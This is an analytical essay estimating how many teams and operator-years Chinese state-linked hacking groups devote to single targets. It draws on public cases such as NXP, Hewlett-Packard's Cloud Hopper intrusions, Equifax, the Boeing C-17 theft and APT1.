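The security firm FireEye faced this choice in 2014 with two groups, Moafee and DragonOK. Moafee appeared to work from Guangdong province and targeted governments and the American defence industry. DragonOK appeared to work from Jiangsu and targeted high-tech companies and manufacturers in Japan and Taiwan. According to Dark Reading (2014), the two groups used the same family of back doors, the same program to hide their control servers, and similar phishing emails. Both groups' malware stopped running if it detected only one processor, a sign that an analyst might be examining it in a virtual machine.

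FireEye treated the two groups as separate because their missions and locations differed, but its researcher Thoufique Haq thought they might be subgroups of something larger, and that they were collaborating or handing work over. They were not found in the same victim, so the case is not direct evidence of how much effort is concentrated on one company. It does show that analysts could have counted one group or two, depending on whether they relied on tools or targets.

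Merging groups by their tools soon combines too many of them. Security Affairs' *China-Linked DragonOK APT Group continues updating tools and tactics* reports that DragonOK later used TidePool, malware previously seen with the group Ke3chang. Sophos notes that Ke3chang overlaps with BackdoorDiplomacy, and that BackdoorDiplomacy resembles Cluster Alpha. Merging groups at every such link would put Moafee inside Crimson Palace.

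A tool's value as evidence also changes over time. Only the Winnti Group had ShadowPad until the end of 2019, but by March 2021 ESET knew of at least five other groups that had it. An analyst who still treated ShadowPad as the Winnti Group's signature would have counted at least six groups as one.

Security firms often prefer to track similar hackers as separate groups. Mandiant's *UNC215* describes a group that shares targets and broad techniques with APT27, but Mandiant tracks the two separately because it saw no shared tools or direct connection. FireEye had kept Moafee and DragonOK separate even though they did share tools. Both decisions are sensible if the aim is to avoid blaming the wrong people, but they increase the number of groups counted.

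Adding firms' counts together makes the total less reliable, because two firms may count the same group under different names. For the Exchange attacks, DomainTools' *Examining Exchange Exploitation and its Lessons for Defenders* contrasts ESET's ten groups with the two clusters that another firm, Red Canary, saw besides Hafnium. FireEye had three unattributed clusters, and Packet Storm's *Vexing Mystery Surrounds 0 Day Attacks On Exchange Servers* says it is unclear whether they overlap with ESET's. Firms can reduce the double counting by comparing the groups they track. CrowdStrike and Microsoft have matched more than 80 of their names for hacking groups, but that does not settle whether one of those groups is two teams.

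### From three clusters to a number of teams

An analyst who cannot decide how many teams there are can still put weights on the possibilities. Suppose a company finds clusters X, Y and Z. Its analysts give a weight of 0.20 to one team, 0.30 to two and 0.50 to three. These are assumptions for illustration, since there is no good public record of how often separate clusters turn out to be the same people. The expected number of teams is:

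(1 × 0.20) + (2 × 0.30) + (3 × 0.50) = 2.3

The analysts then discover that X and Y use the same control server. They assume a 60% chance of finding such a link if X and Y are one team, and a 15% chance if they are separate teams that might share a supplier. Z hides its servers, so the analysts learn nothing new about it.

The chance is therefore 0.60 with one team and 0.15 with three. With two teams, X and Y are together in one of the three possible pairings, so the chance is (0.60 + 0.15 + 0.15) ÷ 3 = 0.30. Each revised weight is the initial weight multiplied by its chance, then divided by the sum of those products, 0.285.

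| Teams | Initial weight | Chance of the shared server | Product | Revised weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.26 |

The expected number of teams falls from 2.3 to about 1.8. One is now the most likely number, although there are still more likely to be two or more teams than just one.

How far the expected number falls depends mostly on the 15% rate at which separate teams share servers. If that rate were 30%, the number would fall only to about 2.1, and at 60% the discovery would leave it at 2.3. Given how many Chinese groups seem to use common suppliers, 15% may well be too low. Sophos faced this problem with Cluster Alpha. It found that two back doors, PhantomNet and RUDEBIRD, used the same control server, though other firms had tied them to differently named groups, and it treated both as part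 of one cluster.

Other clues can raise the estimate again. Suppose the analysts learn that X and Y each stole the same password from the same machine, as the two Russian groups did. If they judge this double theft to be four times as likely with separate teams as with one, and independent of the first clue, it cancels the effect of the shared server and the expected number returns to 2.3.

Fewer teams does not always mean less work. With the earlier guess of 2 operator-years per team, the shared server would cut the estimate from 4.6 to about 3.7, but the commands typed in X, Y and Z are the same however many teams typed them. If one team typed them all, it was probably larger or spent more of its time on the company than the guess allows. Where responders can measure the hands-on activity directly, they should trust that measurement over the number of teams.

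### Concentration or coincidence

The most useful evidence is how the intruders behave towards each other. A handover from one group to another during a live session is good evidence of cooperation if the second group has been reliably identified. Mutual avoidance is also good evidence if both groups were active often enough to have collided and the monitoring covered most of the network. A single team might still produce both patterns, but this is less likely if the apparent groups use separate tools and servers and keep separate working habits for months.

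Preparation for a specific target is another good sign. A group that built or configured something for one company before arriving, or came back after losing access, evidently wanted that company. This shows one team's intent, but it doesn't show whether anyone planned the combination of groups. Repeatedly finding the same pair of groups at victims with something in common would help show that. Sophos (2024) later saw Bravo and Charlie move on to other targets, which could test this if they keep choosing the same ones.

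If several groups repeatedly steal the same material, that suggests they are rivals. If they enter through a newly disclosed flaw and then do little or nothing, that suggests their overlap is a coincidence. Shared malware, shared servers and activity during Chinese working hours do not help much, because we would expect them under several of the explanations.

By these standards, Crimson Palace is the only one of the six cases in the previous section with a reasonable public argument for central direction, and that argument is only moderately strong. The rush to exploit Exchange explains Cluster C's return at the telecom operators and the March 2021 break-in at the defence contractor at least as well as an assignment does. Almost nothing is public about how the four groups reported at Mitsubishi Electric behaved towards each other. A tasking order that gave the same company to two teams would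 settle the question, but none has surfaced in any of the six cases.

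## Campaigns that last for years and return after eviction

The total effort also depends on how many years the intruders stay. This is often easier to estimate than the number of teams, because infected machines and surviving logs give at least rough dates. Hackers have stayed inside some companies for five years or more. A campaign that long may have taken a great deal of work or very little, depending mostly on whether anyone was trying to remove the intruders.

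In quiet residence, the company doesn't know about the intruder, who can come and go with little effort. The Dutch chipmaker NXP is a good example. In contested residence, the company finds the intruder and removes their access, and the intruder breaks in again, sometimes repeatedly. Hewlett-Packard is the best-documented example of a long contested residence.

### NXP

Techzine's *What made NXP so valuable to Chinese hackers?* summarises an investigation by the Dutch newspaper NRC, which found that a group called Chimera was in NXP's network from October 2017 to early 2020. The hackers logged in as employees, using details from old data breaches at sites such as LinkedIn and Facebook. Shilov's *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company* adds that they guessed passwords by brute force. They got past NXP's second login check, which was done by phone, by changing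 the phone numbers. They then came back every few weeks to look for new material, and copied chip designs and emails out through ordinary cloud storage.

The intrusion came to light through a breach of Transavia, a Dutch airline whose reservation systems the same hackers got into in September 2019. The security firm Fox-IT noticed heavy traffic between the hackers and Eindhoven, where NXP has its headquarters. NXP said in its 2019 annual report that it had learned in January 2020 of a compromise, was still investigating, and did not believe it had suffered material damage. It later confirmed that the hackers had taken intellectual property.

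Accounts differ slightly on when the intrusion ended. Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese hackers caught stealing chip designs from Dutch semiconductor firm NXP* dates its end to spring 2020. This fits the other dates if NXP took a few months to remove the hackers after finding them.

The dates are better established than who the hackers worked for. According to Security Magazine's *Threat group abuses cloud services, targets semiconductor companies, airline industry*, Fox-IT and its parent NCC Group had moderate confidence that one group was behind the intrusions they had investigated. *Threat Attribution*, by the Taiwanese security firm CyCraft, reports many similarities between that group and Chimera, which the firm had found in Taiwan's chip industry. Fox-IT did not say outright that the group worked for a state. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023) lists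 China as the suspected sponsor.

### How little work two years can take

Nobody outside the group knows how long each visit to NXP took or how many people were involved. Suppose that each one took two person-days and that the hackers came every three weeks for 2.4 years:

2.4 years × 52 weeks ÷ 3 = about 42 visits

42 visits × 2 person-days = 84 person-days

84 ÷ 220 working days = about 0.4 operator-years

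Under these assumptions, one person working full time could have done all of it in under five months. Other guesses give quite different totals, but even a generous one comes to about a year of full-time work for one person.

| Assumed pace over 2.4 years | Person-days | Operator-years |
|---|---|---|
| Half a person-day every five weeks | 12.5 | 0.06 |
| Two person-days every three weeks | 84 | 0.4 |
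| Four person-days every two weeks | 250 | 1.1 |
| One operator working full time throughout | 528 | 2.4 |

The middle rows seem reasonable given Chimera's intrusions in Taiwan. *Operation Chimera*, by Chen, Lin and Jiang, describes a chip company where hackers compromised 15 machines and six user accounts during two days of recorded activity in December 2019. Hackers can therefore get a lot done in a visit of a day or two, though the slides do not include the number of people involved.

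At a second Taiwanese company, the hackers were active for 16 months, from August 2018 to December 2019. They returned about once a quarter to collect new data, in November 2018 and in March, June and September 2019. In November 2019 they came back with a new tool that let them log in to any account with a password of their own, and in December they compromised more machines. Including the start in August 2018, there were seven bouts of activity. If two operators spent a full working week on each, the total would be 70 person-days, or about 0.3 operator-years.

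The group's working pattern allows a rough check on the 84 person-days. Chen and colleagues found that the hackers worked from 8:30 to 20:30, Taiwan time, with an hour's break, from Monday to Friday and on the occasional Saturday. They appear to have worked full time, but they had many targets, including more than seven chip companies in Taiwan as well as NXP and at least one airline. If the group had four operators who divided their time evenly among ten victims, each victim would get 0.4 operator-years per year, and NXP would get about one operator-year over 2.4 years. That is more than 84 person-days, but far less than the length of the intrusion might suggest.

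Both estimates leave out support work, such as developing malware and analyzing stolen data. Chimera probably put little effort into malware, since its main tools were Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for security testing, and programs that anyone could download. Understanding stolen chip designs would take engineers, and could easily take longer than stealing them. Even so, NXP did not occupy a team full-time for two and a half years, because the team was mostly busy elsewhere.

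The same arithmetic suggests that two longer campaigns took less work than their length implies. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2012 that hackers, apparently in China, had read files at Nortel, a Canadian maker of telecom equipment, from at least 2000 until about the time of its bankruptcy in 2009. They used passwords stolen from seven top managers, including the chief executive. In 2024 the German broadcaster ZDF and the magazine Der Spiegel reported that hackers had spied on Volkswagen between 2010 and 2015 and taken as many as 19,000 documents, many of them about engines and gearboxes. At the pace assumed for NXP, nine years at Nortel would come to about 1.4 operator-years and five years at Volkswagen to 0.8. The number of documents taken is a poor measure of effort, since a single command can copy a whole folder.

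Nortel does not fit the quiet pattern perfectly, because it noticed the intruders in 2004. It changed the seven passwords, but according to the employee who led its investigation, it did little else, and the intruders carried on. This was technically an eviction, but they probably needed very little effort to survive it.

### Hewlett-Packard

Hewlett-Packard (HP) fought back much harder. It ran computer systems for hundreds of other companies, a business that passed to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) when HP split in 2015, and then to a new company, DXC, in 2017. The fullest account is *Inside the West's failed fight against China's 'Cloud Hopper' hackers* (Stubbs, Menn and Bing, 2019), a Reuters investigation based on interviews with 30 people and on internal company documents.

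HP first found malicious code on one of its servers in 2012. The outside experts it called in found infections dating back to at least January 2010. HP's security staff tracked the intruders and planned an eviction to close all their known footholds at once, so that the intruders could not use one to rebuild the others. The intruders came back anyway, and HP and its successor kept evicting them, only for them to return, for at least five years.

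The intruders seem to have known about planned evictions, since they copied large amounts of data shortly before them. They also repeatedly stole whole directories of login details, which let them impersonate hundreds of employees. A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Fox Business as *Major US companies breached, robbed, and spied on by Chinese hackers*, offers an explanation for the foreknowledge. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the hackers had access to HPE's own incident response team. One said the hackers watched the team clean infected systems and then got back into them.

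In 2015 the FBI warned HPE that some of its machines were communicating with an outside server. HPE merged three investigations into one, called Tripleplay. By late 2016 its executives had a presentation listing up to 122 compromised systems under HPE's management and another 102 that were due to pass to DXC. The total of up to 224 machines is a poor measure of the attackers' labour, because an operator with a stolen administrator password can infect dozens of machines in an afternoon, and many may be kept as unused spares.

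HP's customers were a large part of its appeal to the hackers. Once inside, the hackers looked for jump servers, the machines that HP's administrators used to connect to customers' networks. Western governments and security firms call the wider campaign against such service providers Cloud Hopper. By mid-2017 HPE was tracking its investigations on a chart, with separate code names for customers including a Brazilian mining company, a Finnish industrial group and a Swiss maker of seeds and pesticides.

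HP's secrecy probably helped the intruders, because customers who didn't know about them couldn't close their own side of the connection. In 2015 investigators found at least four HP machines, all dedicated to the travel booking company Sabre, sending large amounts of data to an outside server. Two former employees said management limited what HP's own defenders could investigate and warned them against telling Sabre everything. The Journal found that HPE sometimes told customers they were safe while the hackers were getting back into their networks. HPE said it had worked hard to protect its customers and strongly denied failing to cooperate fully with the authorities.

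This makes HP's share of the effort difficult to calculate. Work on a jump server counts towards HP if the hackers aimed to steal from HP, but towards a customer if they aimed to reach that customer. The hackers also stored stolen files on their victims' networks, and one company found data from at least five others on its systems. An investigator who saw hackers packing up files there might have been seeing the last stage of a theft from another company.

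### Ericsson

Ericsson, the Swedish maker of telecom equipment, was one of those customers. Stubbs and colleagues report that suspected Chinese hackers broke in five times between 2014 and 2017. The security staff named their responses after types of wine. The one called Pinot Noir began in September 2016, when Ericsson found that the intruders were back a year after it had repelled a wave of attacks. This time it could see that they had got in through its connection to HPE.

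People with knowledge of the intrusions called them persistent and pervasive. The hackers altered logs, deleted files and searched for documents containing particular strings of characters. They signed some of their malware with digital certificates stolen from large technology companies so that it would pass for legitimate software. Stealing those certificates added to the support effort.

Ericsson could not always tell what the hackers wanted. Sometimes they seemed to be after project schedules, and once they took product manuals, some of which were already public. A well-briefed team would probably not have taken public manuals. Ericsson declined to discuss the incidents in detail, but said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its infrastructure to attack a customer successfully.

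CERT-EU's *Western technology firms targeted by Chinese threat actors* (2019), a memo from the team that protects the EU institutions' networks, argues that companies competing with Chinese firms had become priority targets. Its example is Ericsson, which competes with Huawei in 5G. This is plausible, but the memo relies on public information, mainly the Reuters report, so it is not independent evidence. Ericsson was also one of hundreds of companies the hackers could reach once inside HPE.

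Reuters does not say how the hackers got in the other four times. If they found a new way in each time, they worked hard to get back into Ericsson in particular. If they always came through HPE, the five intrusions may largely reflect HPE's failure to get rid of them. Figures on how often they returned to HPE's less interesting customers would also help, but nobody has published them.

### Who was inside Hewlett-Packard

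Western officials told Reuters that the attackers were multiple hacking groups backed by the Chinese government. The most feared was APT10, which American prosecutors say the Ministry of State Security directed. Reuters does not name the others or say how the officials told them apart.

Other evidence suggests that there were several teams, but it is weaker evidence that they came from several groups. The hackers' behaviour varied after they crossed from a service provider into a customer's network, and people aware of the operation concluded that the teams had different skills and tasks. One source compared some of the intruders to "drunken burglars" who got lost and seemed to take files at random. A single experienced group with some new recruits might look much the same.

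Kris McConkey, an investigator at the consultancy PwC, saw a clearer division of labour. According to Fox Business, one set of hackers, which he called the "Tuesday team", would check that the stolen passwords still worked, and another would often come in a few days later to take the data. This suggests that one organisation had split a routine job between two teams. But McConkey was describing what he had learned about APT10 from PwC's clients, so we cannot infer from his account who else was inside HP.

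HP's earliest known infections are from January 2010, while the Journal's sources describe APT10 as a serious problem at HPE from at least early 2014. APT10 may have been there all along, or someone else may have been responsible for part of the first four years. The summary table in CERT-EU's memo lists only APT10 for the whole period from 2010 to 2017, although the Reuters report it relies on mentions several groups.

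If there were several intruders, some of the apparent returns may have been first visits by someone else. HP would have had to evict intruders repeatedly in either case.

### What an eviction costs the intruder

An eviction undoes some of the intruders' work. The company resets the stolen passwords, removes the back doors and blocks the outside servers the intruders used. If it shares what it has learned, the same malware and servers may stop working against other victims too. To return, the intruders may need a new way in, new tools and new servers, and then they have to learn what has changed in the network.

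If a return takes two operators four weeks and other staff spend 20 days on malware and servers, it takes 60 person-days in total. Five intrusions involve four returns, so returning to a company in Ericsson's position would take the attacker 240 person-days, or about 1.1 operator-years, not counting the work of stealing anything. If one of the four returns came through a supplier that the attacker already controlled and took only five person-days, the total would fall to about 0.8 operator-years. All these inputs are guesses, but the returns alone could easily take more work than the whole NXP intrusion.

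A group's return after eviction is better evidence that a company is a priority than a long stay nobody contested. A group that is hacking hundreds of companies can move on when one locks it out. If it works to get back in, it probably expects more from that company than from spending the same time elsewhere. The inference is weaker if returning takes little effort, as it may have at HP, where the hackers had many stolen passwords and could watch the defenders at work.

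The hacking group Velvet Ant put considerable effort into returning after it was evicted. Sygnia, an Israeli firm that investigates intrusions, reported in 2024 that the group had stayed in the network of a large organisation in East Asia for about three years. When Sygnia removed the group from ordinary computers, it moved to older Windows servers that the security software did not cover. It also used an outdated network appliance made by the American company F5 to pass commands to its malware inside the network. Sygnia later found that the group had exploited a zero-day in Cisco network switches, which defenders can rarely inspect from the inside.

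Velvet Ant moved each time to systems that were harder to monitor, and some of the moves needed specialised knowledge. The zero-day is the strongest sign of commitment, though the group may have bought it or also used it against other victims. Other hackers have also responded to defenders by putting in more effort, and kept developing new exploits during a long contest with Sophos over its firewalls.

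In 2025 Sygnia described another group, Weaver Ant, which had been inside a large Asian telecom operator for more than four years despite repeated attempts to remove it. Sygnia found the group while finishing a different investigation, when an account that responders had disabled was switched back on from a server they had not known was compromised. That server held a version of China Chopper, the small web server script also found at the American defence contractor. Weaver Ant had planted such scripts on many internal servers and passed commands from one to the next. It survived partly because, when defenders removed one script, it could carry on through the others.

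Fox-IT, by contrast, saw no further sign of Chimera after removing the group from its victims' networks in April 2020, according to Christo Butcher, the firm's head of threat intelligence, in SC Media's *Hackers hijacked cloud accounts of high-tech and aviation firms*. Butcher took the group's stay of up to three years as evidence that it wanted long-term access. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the group would make the effort to break in again. Chimera may also have come back unnoticed, with new tools or to companies that were not Fox-IT's customers.

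### BRICKSTORM and F5

Recent intruders have tried to avoid eviction by hiding where defenders don't usually look. Google and Mandiant reported in September 2025 that hackers using BRICKSTORM, a back door for network equipment, had stayed undetected for 393 days on average, more than three times Mandiant's 2025 median for espionage. The comparison is rough, because a few very long cases can raise an average but hardly affect a median. In one case CISA described, the hackers had access from April 2024 until at least September 2025.

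These long intrusions may take more work than the one at NXP. Mandiant had not seen the hackers reuse a malware sample or control server address across victims, so someone had to prepare new ones each time. In one case, after the victim had started investigating, the hackers installed a copy of the malware set to stay silent until a date months later, so that they could survive an eviction.

Google and Mandiant reported in February 2026 that a group using BRICKSTORM had been exploiting a zero-day in Dell backup software since at least mid-2024. In September 2025 the group replaced some copies of BRICKSTORM with a newer back door, GRIMBOLT. Google could not tell whether the group had planned the change or was reacting to the investigators. If it was reacting, publicity alone had forced it to replace some of its tools, as an eviction would have.

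F5, whose appliance Velvet Ant had used, disclosed in October 2025 that hackers working for a state had had long-term access to the systems on which it develops its main product. They took some of the product's source code and details of flaws that F5 had not yet made public. F5 discovered the intrusion in August 2025 and did not name the state. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, linked the hackers to China and reported that they had been in F5's systems since late 2023.

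The hackers may not have spent long in F5's network, but analysts could spend years searching the stolen code for flaws to use against F5's customers. As with HP, some of the effort against F5 was probably aimed at other organisations.

### The campaigns that nobody has found

These campaigns are public because someone eventually noticed them, often by luck. NXP's intruders were discovered because they also attacked an airline. The Taiwanese company that Chimera visited every quarter learned of the intrusion only because a business partner saw odd activity coming from its network. An intruder who was a little more careful, or chose different victims, might still be undetected.

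The number of such intruders that remain depends on how likely defenders are to find them. If the chance of discovery is 30% a year, about 17 of every 100 quiet intrusions will still be secret after five years, assuming no intruder leaves. If the chance is 10%, about 59 will be. Nobody knows the true rate, because it can only be estimated from intrusions that somebody has found.

Long campaigns also tend to become public years after they end. The Nortel intrusion became public about three years after it ended, the NXP intrusion after more than three, and the Volkswagen intrusion after roughly nine. Several long campaigns of the early 2020s have probably ended without becoming public yet, so a list of known cases will undercount recent ones.

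The list is also misleading in the other direction, because reporters have little reason to write about a hacker who broke in, found nothing and left after a week, or one who gave up after the first eviction. The famous cases are much longer than a typical intrusion, so a company should not assume that every state hacker who gets in will fight to stay for five years.

Cases in which a company fights an intruder for years are probably easier to learn about than quiet ones. By the fifth year, dozens of employees, consultants and customers know about the fight, and some of them will talk to reporters. But the company must also be able to recognise a returning intruder. A company with weak security might go through the same cycle as HP without connecting the incidents, and would then report several small breaches, or none.

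Even in known cases, it is often unclear when a campaign ended. The Journal reviewed data showing that thousands of internet addresses around the world were still contacting APT10's network between April and mid-November 2019, after the indictments and the publicity about Cloud Hopper. Some of this traffic may have come from companies the group was still stealing from, and some from forgotten back doors that still connected automatically.

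## How many people work on one target

The estimates for NXP depend on guesses about the size of the hacking team and the share of its time spent on the company. The best available check on those guesses is court papers and leaked files, which sometimes name the people involved. These sources cover only a handful of cases, and most of their content comes from prosecutors seeking a conviction or hackers seeking their next payment.

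### Equifax

Equifax, an American credit reporting company, keeps financial records on a large part of the US population. In 2020 a grand jury in Atlanta charged four members of the Chinese army with hacking it in 2017. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud* names them as Wu Zhiyong, Wang Qian, Xu Ke and Liu Lei, all members of the army's 54th Research Institute.

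The indictment alleges that the hackers got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, the software behind Equifax's website for disputing errors in credit records. They explored the system, collected login details, and spent several weeks running queries to learn how Equifax had organised its databases. They then compressed the records they wanted, split them into smaller files and downloaded them, taking the personal data of about 145 million Americans.

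The department calls this a "three-month long campaign". If all four worked on nothing else for three months, the total is easy to calculate:

4 operators × 0.25 years = 1 operator-year

The department's announcement does not give exact dates. Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, dates the intrusion only to the months leading up to July 2017. If it lasted two and a half months, the total falls to about 0.8.

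Either figure assumes that the four worked full time, and there is some reason to doubt that. They ran about 9,000 queries, according to the indictment. Three months is 55 working days, so each of the four would have run about 41 queries a day. If each query took five minutes of someone's attention, all of them would take 750 hours, or about 0.4 operator-years. At one minute each, they would take less than 0.1 operator-years. Someone also had to explore the network and move the data, but the four may well have had time for other targets.

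The accused allegedly deleted their compressed files and wiped log files every day. Somebody may therefore have worked on Equifax daily, though a script could have done the wiping. They also sent their traffic through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries. Any colleagues who rented and maintained those servers count as part of the support effort, as does anyone who later searched the stolen records.

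The Equifax hack shows how little labour a valuable theft can need. It may have taken unusually little, because Equifax kept what the hackers wanted in databases that they could copy once. A company whose secrets change every month would give hackers more reason to stay.

### Boeing's C-17

The theft of files on the C-17, a military transport aircraft built by Boeing, is much better documented because the people involved discussed it by email. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman with an aviation supply company, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring with two people in China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin* dates the conspiracy from October 2008 to May 2014 and describes each person's role.

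One of the two men in China broke into company networks and emailed Su lists of the files he could reach. Su told him which ones to steal and translated some of the results into Chinese. All three wrote reports explaining why the stolen information was valuable. Only the first man was clearly an operator in the sense used here. Su did support work, and the plea agreement doesn't show whether the other man in China did any hacking.

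The emails show that hacking and choosing files were closely linked. On 14 December 2009, Su emailed the hacker the names and positions of American executives under the subject line "Target". By 21 January 2010, the hacker had a list of C-17 files and asked Su which were important. Su sent back a marked copy four days later.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016), Su marked up a list that was 1,467 pages long. He highlighted 146 files and folders on it. At a minute a page, reading the list would have taken about 24 hours, or three working days. Those few days of work could spare a hacker who knew nothing about aircraft from downloading and opening thousands of useless files.

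#### What the hackers claimed

The hackers described their results in the "C-17 Project Reconnaissance Summary", which is quoted at length in a strongly partisan book excerpt in The Washington Times (2019). According to the summary, preparations began in early 2009 and the group first broke into Boeing's internal network in January 2010. The group found 18 domains and about 10,000 machines there, and took 65 gigabytes of C-17 material in 630,000 files and 85,000 folders. The project took one year and cost 2.7 million yuan, which the newspaper converts to about $393,000.

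Most of these figures have no independent support. The U.S. Department of Justice told the court that the hacker had claimed 85,000 files, so somebody probably confused files with folders. The Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government* puts the theft from Boeing at more than 630,000 files, but that closely matches the hackers' own number and probably comes from it. An FBI agent wrote in an affidavit that the hackers might have exaggerated, but found evidence that they had succeeded "to some degree". Boeing denied that anyone had compromised its network, according to SC Magazine's *The long and winding road*.

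Prosecutors also acknowledged that they did not know which company's computers some of the stolen files came from, because contractors share documents. Some of the work the hackers described as an attack on Boeing may therefore have been directed at its partners.

The summary's intended reader is also unclear. The Washington Times says it went to senior people in the Chinese army, while SC Magazine reports that it was in an email between Su's two partners on 13 August 2012. The summary describes the project as cost-effective and the team as ready for a new mission, so it reads like a pitch to someone with a budget. But it may have been a draft, and no public evidence shows that a superior approved its figures.

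The "one year" is also ambiguous. It may have started with the preparations, in which case it was almost over when the group got in, or with the break-in, in which case the preparations add up to another year. Either way, the group worked on Boeing for months before there was anything for Boeing to detect, and dwell time excludes that work. CNN (2019) reports that Su and his partners then had access for three years before anyone discovered the intrusion.

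#### From money to people

We can convert a cost into an amount of labour if we know what each person cost. The summary does not break down its budget, so we assume that a hacker or analyst cost 150,000 yuan a year, including office and equipment.

2,700,000 yuan ÷ 150,000 yuan per person-year = 18 person-years

That estimate is too high if the group spent a lot on other things, as it suggests in the summary by crediting "a prodigious quantity of tools, routes, and servers". Carr (2014), in *Su Bin, Lode-Tech, And Privatizing Cyber Espionage In The PRC*, describes servers in the United States, Korea and Singapore, and equipment rooms in Macao and Hong Kong, from which someone carried the stolen material into mainland China by hand. If half the money went on such things, the rest would pay for 9 person-years. If people also cost twice as much as assumed, it would pay for 4.5.

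The true amount of labour could be higher or lower than the claimed cost suggests. A team might inflate its costs to get reimbursed, or leave some out to look efficient. It is especially unclear whether the figure includes salaries. Carr, who wrote soon after the arrest, took Su's partners for mercenaries, but prosecutors later told the court that both were military officers. If the army was already paying them, the 2.7 million yuan may not include their time.

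Prosecutors argued that the hackers' operating costs were similar to the loss they had calculated, between $1.5 million and $1.9 million. Those costs covered several projects. Dividing them evenly among four gives roughly $380,000 to $470,000 per project, which is close to the C-17 claim. But the number of projects is a guess, and these costs also come from the hackers' own reports, so the match shows at best that the hackers were consistent.

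The other projects are probably better evidence about labour than the money is, because people with this many targets cannot have spent six years on Boeing alone. Carr lists reports by the same people on F-22 fighter data, 20 gigabytes taken from an American military contractor, the suppliers of an American drone project, and a joint Russian and Indian missile programme. Su and the hacker also handled a flight test plan for the F-35 fighter.

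A low estimate for hands-on work is 0.25 operator-years, based on one operator spending a quarter of his time on the C-17 for a year. A high estimate is 4 operator-years, assuming both officers were operators and spent half their time on it for four years, one year preparing and three with access. The Washington Times describes Su and the officers as directing a larger team of hackers, which could make even 4 too low, but the court papers attribute the break-ins to one man.

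As at NXP, reading the files may have taken longer than stealing them. If the hackers really took 630,000 files, spending one minute on each would take about 6 person-years, though nobody would need to read them all.

The hackers' labour also looks small beside the labour that went into what they stole. Skilled employees spent nearly 60,000 hours on the F-35 flight test plan alone, according to the sentencing papers. That is about 34 person-years. A file like that may take seconds to copy. Su translated the plan into Chinese.

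### APT1

Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) allows a different kind of estimate, which divides a whole organisation's work among its victims. The report identifies the hacking group APT1 with Unit 61398, an army unit in Shanghai, and covers seven years of intrusions at the 141 victims mentioned earlier. In the 91 cases where Mandiant knew when the intrusion had ended, the group kept its access for an average of 356 days. The longest intrusion lasted 1,764 days, almost five years.

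Mandiant thinks that the group had "at least dozens, but potentially hundreds of human operators". It does not give a narrower range, so take 50 and 300 as convenient stand-ins for dozens and hundreds. If that many people worked for seven years, and all their work went to the 141 known victims, the division is:

50 operators × 7 years ÷ 141 victims = about 2.5 operator-years per victim

300 operators × 7 years ÷ 141 victims = about 15 operator-years per victim

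Both results are almost certainly too high for an average victim. Mandiant believed it had seen only a small fraction of the group's activity. The operators' total working time is the same however many victims there were, so each victim Mandiant missed lowers the average. If it knew about one victim in five, there were about 705, and the range falls to between 0.5 and 3 operator-years. If it knew about one in ten, the range is about 0.25 to 1.5.

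The calculation also assumes that the group stayed the same size throughout. Mandiant based its estimate partly on the number of servers the group was using at the time of writing, which it put at more than 1,000. Mandiant saw more new victims each year, although it notes that its view of the group was also improving. If the group grew steadily from almost nothing to 300 people, its average size was about 150, and the results for 300 operators should be halved.

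#### How good the count of operators is

The number of operators is the weakest figure in this calculation. Mandiant inferred it mainly from the size of the group's infrastructure, but one person with a few scripts can manage many servers. Mandiant identified only three individuals by their online personas. At least two of them wrote malware, and the malware writers may have spent little time inside victims' networks.

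Recorded logins are consistent with a much smaller group. Over two years, Mandiant confirmed 1,905 logins to the group's servers through Remote Desktop, a program for controlling a computer from a distance. That is about four per working day. If each led to half a day's work, two people could have done it all. But Mandiant could watch only some of the servers, and the same operators could connect in other ways, so the count may miss some of their activity.

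The number of simultaneous victims is better evidence for a large group. Mandiant saw APT1 steal from dozens of organisations at around the same time, and compromise at least 17 new ones in January 2011. A group of 50 operators would have had only about three for each new victim, even if it ignored all the old ones. Fewer might have been enough, since many victims probably needed attention only occasionally. APT1 returned to its victims periodically rather than every day, much like the intruders at NXP.

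The size of the unit's buildings is a poor guide to its number of hackers. Mandiant estimated that the 12-storey main building had room for about 2,000 people, and that the unit employed hundreds or perhaps thousands. Counting all 2,000 for seven years would give about 99 person-years per known victim. But that total would include managers and clerks, and the department above the unit also did other kinds of signals intelligence.

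Still, a group like this needs many people who never work inside a victim's network. Mandiant expected that APT1 relied on linguists, malware authors, people to research targets, and industry experts who could turn a customer's request into instructions for the operators. Others had to pass the stolen files to whoever had asked for them, buy computers and handle the money. Mandiant does not estimate how many of these people there were for each operator, but if there were two, the total labour per victim would be three times the hands-on figure.

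#### Why the average hides the priority targets

A group can spend much more time on some victims than on others. Mandiant saw APT1 take 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation over ten months, while some of its other victims may have lost only a few mailboxes.

Suppose again that there were 705 victims, and that the most valuable tenth took up half of the group's time. Each of these 70 or so companies would then get about 2.5 operator-years if there were 50 operators, or 15 if there were 300. These are the same results as when we divided all the work among the 141 known victims, because including the unknown victims cuts the average to a fifth, while the favoured companies get five times the average. The two effects cancel exactly because of the numbers chosen, but other numbers could also combine a low average with a large effort against a few companies.

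### i-Soon

Files leaked from the contractor i-Soon in February 2024 show a more commercial kind of hacking. The contracts mentioned earlier suggest that the company worked for many police and state security offices at once, so its staff had to divide their time among many customers and targets.

In March 2025 American prosecutors charged two police officers and eight i-Soon employees: the chief executive, the chief operating officer, the sales director and five technical staff. Of the ten defendants, only the technical staff might have done the hacking, and perhaps not all of them. Their number doesn't establish the size of a team, because prosecutors may have identified only some of its members, and the five may not have worked together.

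The prosecutors alleged that i-Soon charged the ministries about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. If all of that money went to labour, and a hacker cost $25,000 a year (another assumption), each inbox would have taken 0.4 to 3 person-years of work.

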